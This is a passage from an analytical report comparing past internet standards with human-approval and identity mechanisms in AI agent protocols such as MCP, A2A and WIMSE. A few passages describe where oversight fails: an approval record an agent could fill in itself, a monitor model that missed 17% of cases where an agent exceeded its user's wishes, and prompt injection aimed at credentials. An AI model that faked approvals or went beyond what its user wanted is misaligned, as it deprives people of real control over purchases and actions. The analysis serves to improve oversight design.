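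### Designing for conflict

David Clark, who led the development of the internet's protocols in the 1980s, later criticized the idea that engineers could decide such questions in advance. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) uses "tussle" to mean the continuing contest among users, companies and governments with different interests. For instance, employers put staff behind firewalls, and staff tunnel around them. The paper's main advice is to design systems that leave room for this contest and let its outcome vary from place to place, because people will break or bypass a design that dictates one result.

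The first of two more specific principles is that designers should separate disputed functions from everything else, even if this makes the system somewhat less efficient. The DNS did not do this. It used the same names to identify machines and to express trademarks, so legal fights over brands disrupted the basic naming system. The second principle is that designers should give every party a choice. Email users, for example, can pick their own mail servers and so can leave an unreliable provider. For agent payments, the separation principle would count against using a single signature both to approve a purchase and to let a shop share the customer's data, because a dispute about data could then disrupt approvals.

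Clark and colleagues also explain why some features fail. Network providers disliked source routing, which lets a sender choose the path its data takes across the internet, because it overrode their business agreements and brought them no money. A rule that network devices must disclose any limits they impose would be "a courtesy, not a real requirement", because nobody could enforce it. Encryption, by contrast, needs no cooperation from those handling a message, who will be tempted to look at it if they can read it.

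This approach is less helpful when one side is much stronger. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that choice can burden inexperienced users, and suggest that rating services or preconfigured software could help. But if an agent's maker preconfigures the approval settings and also earns a fee on each sale, the apparent choice may mostly benefit the maker. Clark and colleagues do say that no design is neutral, and recommend that designers at least consider who can see the consequences of a choice. Clark returned to the subject in 2017, at an IETF session on whether protocols can affect human rights. CircleID's *Human Rights and Regular Internet Users* (2017) praised the talk for pointing out that people work around designs that don't allow for tussle, but complained that the wider discussion had focused on a very narrow set of issues.

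### Doubts about rights by design

Mueller and Badiei (2019) make the most direct challenge to this literature in *Requiem for a Dream*. They object to what they see as poorly theorized attempts to connect standards with human rights, and they regard rights as mainly a political and institutional achievement. They argue that talk of governing through architecture oversimplifies the relationship between technology and society, and they offer two cases from standards work that they think can count as evidence against some of the claims.

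Farzaneh Badiei took the criticism further with the historian Bradley Fidler in *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021), which argues that protocols do not protect or harm rights on their own and that researchers have to examine them in context. In a message about that work to an internet history mailing list, titled *A paper*, Badiei called it "very difficult if not impossible" to build such values into the internet's architecture. Cath and Floridi, who interviewed IETF participants and observed their work, argue instead that the IETF has a moral obligation to foster human rights through its standards.

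The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Winner presented his theory as a complement to social explanations. Grover, who argued against Mueller and Badiei, warned in a 2022 draft of human rights guidelines for engineers that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone. The two sides still disagree about how much a design can accomplish when institutions are indifferent or hostile.

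John Levine, a longtime participant in internet standards work, complained in the *A paper* thread that Badiei and Fidler had missed how little the research group on human rights had to do with the IETF's work. If so, the group's lack of influence isn't good evidence that values can't shape protocols, because engineers may never have tried its methods. Features that reached working products are better evidence of whether values can shape protocols.

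### Four IETF statements of value

The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which also contains policy statements and research. Not all RFCs are binding. Four of them show how the community turned general values into advice or rules for designers.

RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, appeared in May 2000 after work on internet telephony had raised the question of whether standards should support interception. The IETF decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards. Its leadership argued mainly on technical and practical grounds that an internet standard has to work in countries with different laws, and that extra access mechanisms make a system more complex and so less secure. The document explicitly takes no moral position on wiretapping, and it encourages anyone who builds such a mechanism to publish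 the design so that others can look for flaws. Cisco did so in 2004 with an interception architecture for its own equipment, which the IETF's policy could not prevent because it covered only the IETF's own work.

Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, in May 2014, a year after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of US and British surveillance. It treats mass surveillance as a technical attack that designers should mitigate where possible, regardless of who carries it out or why. Anyone who writes a new specification must be able to explain how they considered the problem. The document is a Best Current Practice, which represents the consensus of the IETF, but it doesn't require a particular design.

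The human rights work began separately. *Human Rights…. and IETF Protocols?* (York, 2015) described a proposal, made at a meeting in Dallas that March, to form a research group on the subject. *On the Politics of Standards* (ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter, 2017) was still setting out competing answers to whether protocols are political at all. The group's main product, RFC 8280 by Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath, came out in October 2017. It gives engineers questions to ask about matters such as privacy, censorship and access for people with disabilities. A draft by ten Oever makes clear that RFC 8280 is a research document published for information, not a standard. The same is true of its 2024 update, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024). An engineer can therefore ignore the questions without breaking any IETF rule. *Human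 Rights Are Not a Bug* (ten Oever) proposes making human rights assessments of internet infrastructure a regular duty rather than an occasional exercise.

RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which Mark Nottingham wrote for the Internet Architecture Board in August 2020, says that the IETF should favor end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. By end users, it means people, not the companies that run networks or websites. It cites the web browser, which technical documents call the user agent, as a good example of software that stands between a person and a service and limits what the service can do. The browser is an imperfect model for AI agents because it leaves most decisions to the person using it. An AI agent that serves its principal badly could make many more of those decisions before anyone noticed.

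Of these documents, RFC 7258 probably had the most visible effect on design, although other pressures worked in the same direction. While the IETF was preparing version 1.3 of TLS, the web's encryption protocol, some banks and data-center operators asked for a way to keep decrypting traffic inside their own networks. The IETF did not adopt one. ETSI, a European standards body that also writes interception standards, published a variant with that capability in 2018, but browsers had no reason to support it, and it did not spread across the public web. Ten Oever reports that the IETF community consistently tries to resist standardizing surveillance. The fate of the ETSI variant suggests that such resistance works best when the main software makers share it.

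### Interception in telephone networks

Telephone standards took the other course because the law required it. Under the US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, telephone companies must be able to isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to investigators with legal authorization. Industry bodies then wrote technical standards to meet the requirement. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changing existing equipment, and courts could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers. The interception features are still in place more than thirty years after the law passed.

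The Act also creates a form of accountability. An interception on a company's premises must have legal authorization, and an individual employee of the company must take part in activating it. Legislators wanted someone at the company who could notice a missing or improper order, rather than relying on the equipment to recognize a lawful request.

In Athens in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the phones of more than 100 people, including the Greek prime minister, through Vodafone's mobile network. Ericsson, which made the network's switches, had built interception functions into them for customers who needed them. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explain that Vodafone had not bought the management software that staff would normally use to operate and monitor those functions. Its staff therefore had no means of supervising the functions, which the intruders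 used without the company's knowledge.

American officials disclosed a much larger intrusion in 2024. A group linked to the Chinese government, named Salt Typhoon by Microsoft, had entered several US telecommunications networks. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the group had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The interception law had required companies to maintain systems that held unusually valuable information, though it did not necessarily give the intruders their way in, since they also exploited ordinary security weaknesses. A month later, the cybersecurity agency advised people at high risk to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message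 from reading it.

Interception partly supports Mueller and Badiei's argument, because a legislature created the requirement and the standards bodies mainly worked out how to meet it. But the way the requirement was implemented also had consequences that legislators did not choose. Once manufacturers had built the capability into equipment for a worldwide market, it could reach networks whose operators had never asked for it.

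### Privacy signals that websites could ignore

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, approved the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 as a way to protect privacy on the web. A site published its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and the browser compared it with the user's preferences. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, used a short version of the policy to determine whether to block some cookies, the small files that sites can use to recognize visitors.

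This gave websites a reason to send a policy but no reason to make it accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon et al., 2010) examined short policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176, just over a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid text, which people had recommended online as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. The browser could check whether the expected codes were present, but not how a company used the data it collected. Other major browsers offered little or no support for the standard, and Microsoft eventually removed it from its own browser.

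Do Not Track was a simpler system in which the browser added a signal to each request, asking the site not to track the user. Firefox introduced the signal in 2011, and the W3C formed a working group the same year to define how sites should respond. Privacy advocates and the advertising industry could not agree on what the signal should require, so the group never produced a final standard. It closed in January 2019 because too few companies honored the signal to justify further work.

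In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The main advertising trade group responded that its members did not have to honor it, since the browser maker had made the choice, not the user. The argument suited advertisers, but it wasn't absurd, because a message that software sends for everyone doesn't show what any particular person wants. A signed approval that an agent attaches to every purchase would be open to the same objection, and the objection would be stronger because the approval is supposed to record a decision.

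California passed a law in 2013 that required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but not to obey it. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, works in much the same way, but the state's later privacy laws require many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share personal data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly over its failure to honor the signal. Regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of noncompliance in September 2025, so many businesses were presumably still ignoring it. Both signals required equally little effort from users, and the main difference was that a company could lose money by ignoring the newer one.

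### The spread of web encryption

Encrypted web connections existed from the mid-1990s, mostly for payments and passwords. Firefox measurements published by the nonprofit Let's Encrypt show that roughly a quarter of page loads used encryption in early 2014. The share was just under 40% in December 2015, rose from 46% to 67% during 2017, and had reached 77% by the end of 2018. Google, which counts traffic from Chrome, described a rise from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020, depending on the type of device. The two browsers have different users, which may explain part of the gap. Both sets of figures show that encryption spread very quickly compared with the replacement of the internet's addresses, which has been under way for thirty years.

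Snowden's disclosures helped start the move to encrypted websites, and Google and Let's Encrypt then made it easier or more profitable. In 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, issued free certificates that software could obtain and install automatically. Sites need these digital documents to prove their identity, and owners had previously had to pay for them and install them by hand. In 2018, Chrome started marking all unencrypted pages as "Not secure". None of these steps required visitors to do anything.

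Specifications only partly determined how standards distributed power, because the companies that implemented them could add their own requirements. The IETF published HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's main protocol, in 2015. Its members had failed to agree on making encryption compulsory, so the standard allowed unencrypted connections. But the major browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so websites that wanted the extra speed had to encrypt.

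That supports the rival view, since a few companies with market power achieved what the standards body had not. They succeeded partly because existing protocols let a browser reliably check for itself whether a connection is encrypted and whether the certificate matches the site. P3P failed despite the backing of Internet Explorer's market power, because the browser had no comparable way to check a privacy policy.

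The companies also had little to lose from encryption, which stops network operators and other intermediaries from reading a page request but does not stop Google or Meta from collecting data on its own service. Encryption may even have strengthened the large platforms by hiding that data from their competitors in the network. Ten Oever argues that corporations, which own most of the internet's infrastructure, have not made human rights their top priority. Encryption spread where privacy and corporate interests largely coincided, but an approval step that reduces sales would not align with corporate interests in the same way.

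### When an early feature holds

Three conditions help to explain these outcomes: the other party can detect that a feature is missing and refuse to proceed, the law penalizes those who leave it out, or users can benefit from it without much effort.

| Feature | What the other party can enforce | Legal backing | Cost to users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone interception in the US | Investigators notice if a company delivers nothing | Strong | No effort, but less security | In place for three decades |
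| P3P | A browser can check the form of a policy, not its truth | Weak | Low | Abandoned |
| Do Not Track | Nothing | Disclosure only, in California | Low | Abandoned |
| Global Privacy Control | Very little | Strong in some states | Low | In use, with uneven compliance |
| Web encryption | A browser can check each connection | Little general requirement | Almost none | Most web traffic |

A low burden on users was clearly not enough, since both failed privacy signals required very little of them. The cases that lasted also had either technical enforcement or a legal duty. Encryption lasted without a general legal duty, and Global Privacy Control has so far lasted with very little technical enforcement. These are only five cases, chosen because their outcomes are well known, and the conditions affect one another. For example, a law is easier to enforce when a missing feature is visible. *Aiming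 for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws on a different set of precedents, including telecommunications and the web, and also lists verification among its four main lessons.

PGP, a program for encrypting email, has been available since 1991, and the IETF standardized its message format, but most people never used it because it took too much effort. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only a third of the participants managed to sign and encrypt a message correctly within 90 minutes. By contrast, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people in 2016 without asking them to learn anything.

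Unlike encryption, human approval can't happen entirely in the background, because somebody has to look at the purchase. European law has kept cookie notices on screen for many years, but people often click whatever makes them disappear. If only a legal duty supports human approval, the same could happen to it, with people still pressing the button but hardly anyone reading what they are approving.

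Technical enforcement has a related weakness. A bank's software could reject any payment without a signed approval, just as a browser can reject an invalid certificate. But if an agent can use the signing key, it can fill in the approval record as easily as a website could fill in a P3P policy, and the bank can't tell whether a person approved the payment. A law that penalized false approval records would help if investigators could later find out whether a person had been involved.

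The 1994 interception law avoided much of this difficulty because it applied to a rare event. US courts typically authorize only a few thousand criminal wiretaps a year, so telephone companies can have an employee handle each one. Shopping agents with millions of users may make that many purchases in minutes. A similar rule for agents would be more likely to last if it applied only to purchases that were large, unusual or hard to reverse, which would give a person some reason to read the screen.

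## How agents connect to tools and to each other, and where a person can step in

An approval rule is more likely to last if the other party to an exchange can detect a violation. MCP and A2A both let a person take part in an exchange, but most of their rules about that person apply inside one company's product, where outsiders can't see whether anyone follows them.

### An MCP exchange step by step

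In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that runs the agent is called the host. Inside it, a component called the client manages the connection to an MCP server. Under the protocol's published architecture, the host enforces consent requirements, so the host's maker determines what the user can see and approve.

When the restaurant's agent connects to the inventory server, the client first requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema defining the inputs it accepts. One tool might count stock and another might write off spoiled fish. The list can vary with the access token the client presents, so the server can hide the write-off tool from agents without permission to use it.

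The host passes the list to the AI model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them without a person choosing. The host may then show the user the proposed call and wait for approval, but this confirmation is not a protocol message. The server receives nothing if the user refuses, and it receives the same call whether the user approved it or the host never asked.

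The server then runs the tool and returns a result or an error. Many errors go back to the model, which can correct its input and try again without involving a person.

The server can also reply that it needs input from the user before it can finish, which MCP calls elicitation. For example, the write-off tool could return a form asking whether to discard 12 kilograms of salmon. The client displays the form, then repeats the original call with the user's response attached. The response is "accept", "decline" or "cancel", which covers a user closing the window without choosing.

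An "accept" is weak evidence that a person agreed, because the client software writes it and the user doesn't sign it. A client that accepted every form automatically would send the same message. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) also lets the server set a default answer, which clients SHOULD pre-fill, so the form could appear with "yes" already selected.

To collect passwords or payment credentials, the server has to send the user to a web page instead of using a form, and the client has to show the page's domain and get the user's consent before opening it. An "accept" response means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server gets the outcome from the page itself, where it can require a login or a passkey. This is better evidence than a form provides, because it doesn't depend on the host's report.

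### What the consent rules require

The July 2026 draft revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) states its main consent rule in two ways. The tools page says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. The overview page uses firmer wording, saying that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the overview gives keywords their special meaning only when they are capitalized, and this "must" is not. A host that never asks for confirmation can therefore probably conform if its developer has a good reason. The overview also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles.

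| Rule in the 2026 texts | Strength | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person can refuse tool calls | SHOULD | No |
| The client asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD | No |
| The client shows the user a tool's inputs before sending them | SHOULD | No |
| The client logs tool use for audits | SHOULD | No |
| The client shows which server is asking and offers clear ways to decline or cancel | MUST | No |
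| The client lets the user edit a form before sending it | MUST | No |
| The client gets consent before opening a web page | MUST | No |
| The server does not use forms to request passwords or payment credentials | MUST | Mostly, since the client receives the form |
| The server returns an error if it needs a feature the client has not declared | MUST | Yes |

The server can't verify that the client meets the obligations to its user listed in the table, whether they are MUSTs or SHOULDs. Changing the human-in-the-loop rule from a SHOULD to a MUST would give regulators and customers a clearer standard to cite, but servers still couldn't detect a violation.

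The last rule gives servers some leverage. A client must declare with each request whether it supports elicitation, so the inventory server can refuse to write off stock for any client that can't prompt its user. Browser makers used similar leverage when they supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. But the server can't tell whether a client shows the form to the user or fills it in automatically. It also can't safely rely on a list of reputable products. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), clients report their own names, the protocol does not verify them, and developers SHOULD NOT use them for security decisions.

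### How the rules changed between revisions

The consent principles are almost as old as MCP. In the first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024) already relied on the host to enforce security boundaries. *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025), a blog post from that January, has the same wording on explicit consent as the 2026 draft. The specification has recommended from the start, with the word SHOULD, that a person be able to refuse tool calls.

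The specification added elicitation in June 2025. At first, it only recommended that applications show which server was asking and let users edit their answers, but it now requires both. The November 2025 revision added the web-page route as a second mode of elicitation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Since July 2026, a server may question the user only while it is processing a request from the client, a limit that earlier versions only recommended. The release candidate announcement explained that every question now traces back to something that users "(or their agent)" started (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

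The maintainers also dropped the principle that users must explicitly approve each use of sampling, in which a server requests text from the host's AI model. The principle appeared in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), but the July draft of the overview omits it. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates sampling, which means that new products should not adopt it, but existing products can go on using it for at least twelve months.

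The rules on how a server may question a user have become stricter, but the rule on whether a host has to ask at all has not changed. One likely reason it hasn't is that many agents run when no user is present. Lock-in is a poor explanation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July revision as the fifth release and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. Despite that wide use, the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the sessions on which many servers relied, and developers had to change working software. The maintainers could presumably have changed the rule for hosts from a SHOULD to a MUST as well.

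Under a draft file-transfer extension that the maintainers described in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file, but if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the transfer can go ahead. A person may have written that policy, but nobody has to look at the particular file. Developers will have regular chances to argue for a stricter rule, since Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) promises two revisions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

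### Delegation through A2A

After reading the supplier's Agent Card, the restaurant's agent authenticates itself and sends a message asking for salmon. If the work will take some time, the supplier's agent creates a task, which moves from "submitted" to "working" and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected".

Two other states pause the task. "Input required" means the supplier's agent needs an answer, such as whether trout would do. "Authorization required" means it needs a credential or permission, which the restaurant's side normally obtains outside the A2A conversation, for example through a login page. If the restaurant's agent is working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task too. Agents can therefore pass a question back along the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can answer it.

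A2A does not determine whether that someone is a person. It labels every message from the requesting side with the role "user", but it defines a user as either a human or an automated service, so a log of "user" messages may contain none that a person wrote. The supplier can enforce the pause by refusing to continue, and it can check a credential it receives, but it can't tell whether anyone thought about the order before the credential was issued.

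The requesting side can also ask to cancel a task, although the other agent may reply that it is too late. An owner who notices a mistake can try to stop the order but may not succeed.

Xiong and colleagues include human escalation in the service contract that A2A creates between agents, alongside task states and progress updates. That description is generous, because the protocol only provides a way to pause the task. The application has to determine which purchases need a person, whom to ask, what to show them and how long to wait. It also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the developer treats silence as consent, the person loses most of their control.

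Extensions can move some of these decisions into the exchange. Jones and Blount explain that an agent lists its extensions in its Agent Card and can mark one as required, which means both sides have to understand it before they proceed. The Universal Commerce Protocol already uses an extension to carry AP2 payment authorizations inside A2A messages. A supplier could require an extension that names the person who approved a large order. A restaurant that found this inconvenient could buy from someone else, so the requirement would work best if most suppliers adopted it.

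### The governance gap

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, ask whether existing protocols could support a group of agents that makes decisions together. They derive six requirements from organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards:

- Membership means rules for admitting and removing participants and giving them roles.
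- Deliberation means a structured way to challenge claims and respond.
- Voting covers quorums, rounds and how the group reaches a result.
- Preserved dissent keeps minority positions in the record of the decision.
- Human escalation means conditions and mechanisms for passing a decision to a human authority.
- Audit means a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision.

They then compare these requirements with five specifications as they stood in June 2026. Besides MCP and A2A, these include IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which had already merged into A2A, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents. The fifth is ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

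| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Preserved dissent | Human escalation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

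No protocol fully supports any requirement, and 24 of the 30 entries are "absent". Kang and Diponegoro emphasize that every protocol lacks voting and preserved dissent. Every protocol also lacks human escalation, and that gap matters more for shopping and ordering, where agents seldom need to vote but a person may need to intervene.

The ratings for human escalation seem too harsh. Kang and Diponegoro exclude MCP's elicitation because it asks a user for input rather than routing a group's decision to a human authority under conditions such as low confidence. But they define "partial" as meeting some of a requirement, and elicitation provides a mechanism for human input, though not the conditions that trigger it. For a personal shopping agent, the user is also the relevant authority. A2A's paused states could be rated "partial" on similar grounds, but the paper's explanation of its A2A rating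 doesn't discuss them.

MCP's "partial" rating for audit, however, may now be too high. It is based partly on sessions, which the July revision removed from the protocol. The revision does document a common way to attach tracing identifiers to messages, but Kang and Diponegoro gave A2A no credit for a similar feature because that feature produces no tamper-evident log.

They conclude that governance needs its own layer above the current protocols. In their example, five agents judge whether a proposed system meets compliance rules, and the decision goes to a named vice president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. MCP or A2A could carry that escalation message, but only as ordinary content, with no shared rule requiring the recipient to stop and wait. Without a common format, each company would have to invent its own.

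That is a good argument for a shared format but a weaker one for a separate layer. Kang and Diponegoro accept that A2A extensions could in theory express all six requirements, but note that nobody had proposed one in more than six months. This may mean that few businesses want agents to hold votes. MCP is less suited to group decisions because it connects a client to a server and doesn't define groups. A separate layer could make sense for deliberation among agents from many organizations, but recording who approved an order requires much less.

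deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, would leave most of this to the companies that deploy agents. He wants each agent's design to state which costs, risks or ambiguities trigger human approval. In his evaluation over 10,000 business tasks, agents built this way completed 70.6% safely and successfully, compared with 50.8% for a system with heavy controls but poorly designed agents. He was testing his own proposal, so the size of the advantage deserves some caution. Still, he is probably right that a standard can't set the thresholds, since a $500 fish order is routine for a restaurant and alarming for a household.

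Standards could instead define the form of an escalation and let each company set the threshold. But a new layer would have the same problem as elicitation, because software would also write the message reporting that the vice president had approved.

### How much control an approval prompt provides

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% as they gained experience.

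Most of the actions were probably fine, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that people were careless. Researchers could measure control better by slipping harmful actions into the prompts and counting how often users reject them. The February study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is possible for a programmer at a screen, but mostly not for someone whose shopping agent keeps working after the app closes.

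The usual reply is that agents should ask for approval only before consequential actions. Under deVadoss's scheme, an agent can carry out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget, while people approve those that are irreversible, regulated, ambiguous or high-impact. Anthropic estimated in a February study that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about 8 times in 1,000 actions, and the user would be more likely to read the prompts than if it asked about every action.

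Some services plan to use elicitation this way. In the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says its tools will be able to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Supabase runs its MCP server without sessions, which made elicitation difficult until the July revision. That technical change made human approval easier to offer, although no rule required services to offer it.

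Someone still has to identify the consequential actions. An MCP server can label a tool as one that may destroy data, but the protocol requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Claude Code's auto mode gives the job to another AI model, which blocks actions it judges risky. In Anthropic's tests, that model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so users would not have been asked to approve those actions.

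Leaving the choice to the server works reasonably well for Supabase, which has its own reasons to prevent accidental deletions, but a shop has much less reason to ask customers to confirm a purchase.

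## How an agent proves who it is and who answers for it

Even if a shop can't tell whether a customer approved a purchase, it can still ask whose agent is placing the order. Engineers have proposed several ways to answer, but they use "identity" for different facts, so it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

### Four meanings of identity

An identifier can establish which software is running, which firm operates it, which principal it serves, or whether a human is behind it. A fish supplier might receive an order for 40 kilograms of salmon in a restaurant's name, with a valid certificate showing that it came from version 3.2 of a purchasing agent, which a hosting company runs for several hundred restaurants. The certificate identifies the software and the operator, but the agent would present the same one if it were working for a different customer or a former manager whose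 login nobody had canceled, or if it were following a weekly schedule that nobody had looked at for a year.

Knowing who the principal is doesn't show whether a human is involved. For example, a restaurant company can be the principal for an order that no individual has seen. A person can also prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

Even an agent's software can be hard to identify. One common check uses a hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classifies a hash of an AI model as only a partial identifier, because every agent built from the same release shares it. The hash can't show which of those agents placed a particular order.

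### Workload identity

Large companies already run thousands of programs, known as workloads, that call one another. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives each workload a name and a way to prove it. When a workload starts, a component on the same machine checks facts such as which account is running it and where its code came from. If these match an entry an administrator has registered, the company's identity server signs a certificate linking the workload's name to a public key. The certificate often lasts only about an hour before the system replaces it. Other programs check the server's signature and make the workload prove it holds the matching private key.

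The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is extending this approach across systems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies it to AI agents. Its six authors work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security. Under the draft, every agent MUST have exactly one WIMSE identifier, its credentials MUST expire, and the AI model MUST NOT have access to them. The last rule limits the damage from malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because they can't make the model reveal credentials it doesn't have.

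The draft's rules on identifying people are looser. An agent may act for a user, for another system or on its own behalf. Audit logs MUST record the agent's identifier, but they record the "delegated subject (user or system)" only "when present". A company could therefore follow the draft without naming a person for an agent that acts on its own behalf. If an agent acts for another system, the log can name that system instead of a person.

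Under the draft's stricter approval rule, an agent MUST NOT treat a click on its own confirmation screen as sufficient authorization. The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, which issues access tokens and can ask the user directly, for example through a phone app. This avoids a weakness of MCP's elicitation, where the client software reports the user's answer. However, the authorization server decides whether a request needs the user's confirmation.

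The IETF's status page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues shows that the WIMSE group has since adopted it and that draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it. The July version was marked informational, so it was not on course to become a binding standard. The group still has time to require a named person for consequential actions.

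*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal that builds on the draft, would let one human approval cover many agents. It addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. The person who creates an agent there usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so companies end up sharing one credential among all their agents. Under the proposal, a customer's administrator would instead approve the platform once at each service. The platform would then sign a statement identifying each agent. The proposal would require the service's authorization server to accept agents it has never seen before, though the server could still limit what they are allowed to do.

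This would let a service tell agents apart and see which customer each belongs to. But the administrator's one decision could cover thousands of agents created later, and the proposed statement has no standard field for the person who created the agent. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves agents acting for a user to other specifications. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft does not represent the company's position.

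### Names built on web domains

Workload identity works best when both sides already trust the same identity server, or have agreed to trust each other's. Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant for agents with no such prior arrangement. Once an operator has passed the domain checks, a certificate authority signs a certificate linking the agent's name to its public key. The other agent checks this certificate and can look up the registration in the public log. The log has a summary value computed from all its entries and updated with each new one, so anyone who kept an old summary can detect whether an earlier registration has been deleted or altered.

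According to the Linux Foundation, the specification also covers how to monitor identity records for unauthorized changes. Another of the foundation's projects, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, already supports checking ANS identities.

ANS provides better evidence of who operates an agent than a name the agent declares for itself, but control of a domain doesn't identify a responsible person. Domain registrars collect contact details, but a fraudster can supply false ones. Most registrars also stopped publishing individuals' details after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. A supplier cheated by an agent with a valid ANS name could block the domain, but might need a court's help to find out who owned it.

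### Signed web requests

Many shopping agents visit a shop's website, where they can look like any other browser. Software has traditionally identified itself by including a name in each request, but anyone can copy that name. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google began drafting in 2025, adds a signature. The agent's operator publishes its public keys on its domain, and the operator's software signs each request. The signature covers at least the site's address and the period for which the signature is valid. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the key and checks the signature.

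OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in a similar way in 2025. A shop can use the signature to confirm that OpenAI operates the agent, but not to identify the user who sent it. Because a Web Bot Auth signature need not cover the contents of a request, it is also poor evidence of what the user agreed to buy.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025 and developed with Cloudflare, builds on the same method. The signature also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the shop checks it against the public keys of agents that Visa has approved. The agent can send signed information about the customer as well, such as a partly hidden email address, so that the shop can recognize an existing account holder. This helps identify the principal but doesn't show that the customer knows about the purchase.

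| Design | What the signature covers | Who signs | Who verifies | Must it name a responsible person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE credentials | A workload's name and public key | The operator's identity server | Services that trust that server | No |
| Carleton's proposal | An agent's identifier and properties | The hosting platform | The service's authorization server | No |
| ANS | A domain-based name, version and public key | A certificate authority | The other agent | Domain checks do not identify one |
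| Web Bot Auth | The site's address and a validity period | The agent's operator | The website or its traffic filter | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A web request and its purpose, with optional customer data | The approved agent | The shop or its traffic filter | No, though the data can point to a customer |

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. This would be easier to enforce than a rule that someone review each purchase, because an identity server could refuse to issue a credential without an owner's name. But a company could list one employee as the owner of 5,000 agents, or keep listing an owner who had left. To make owners accountable in practice, a standard would also need rules about how many agents one person can own and what happens when an owner leaves.

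### The case for agent identifiers

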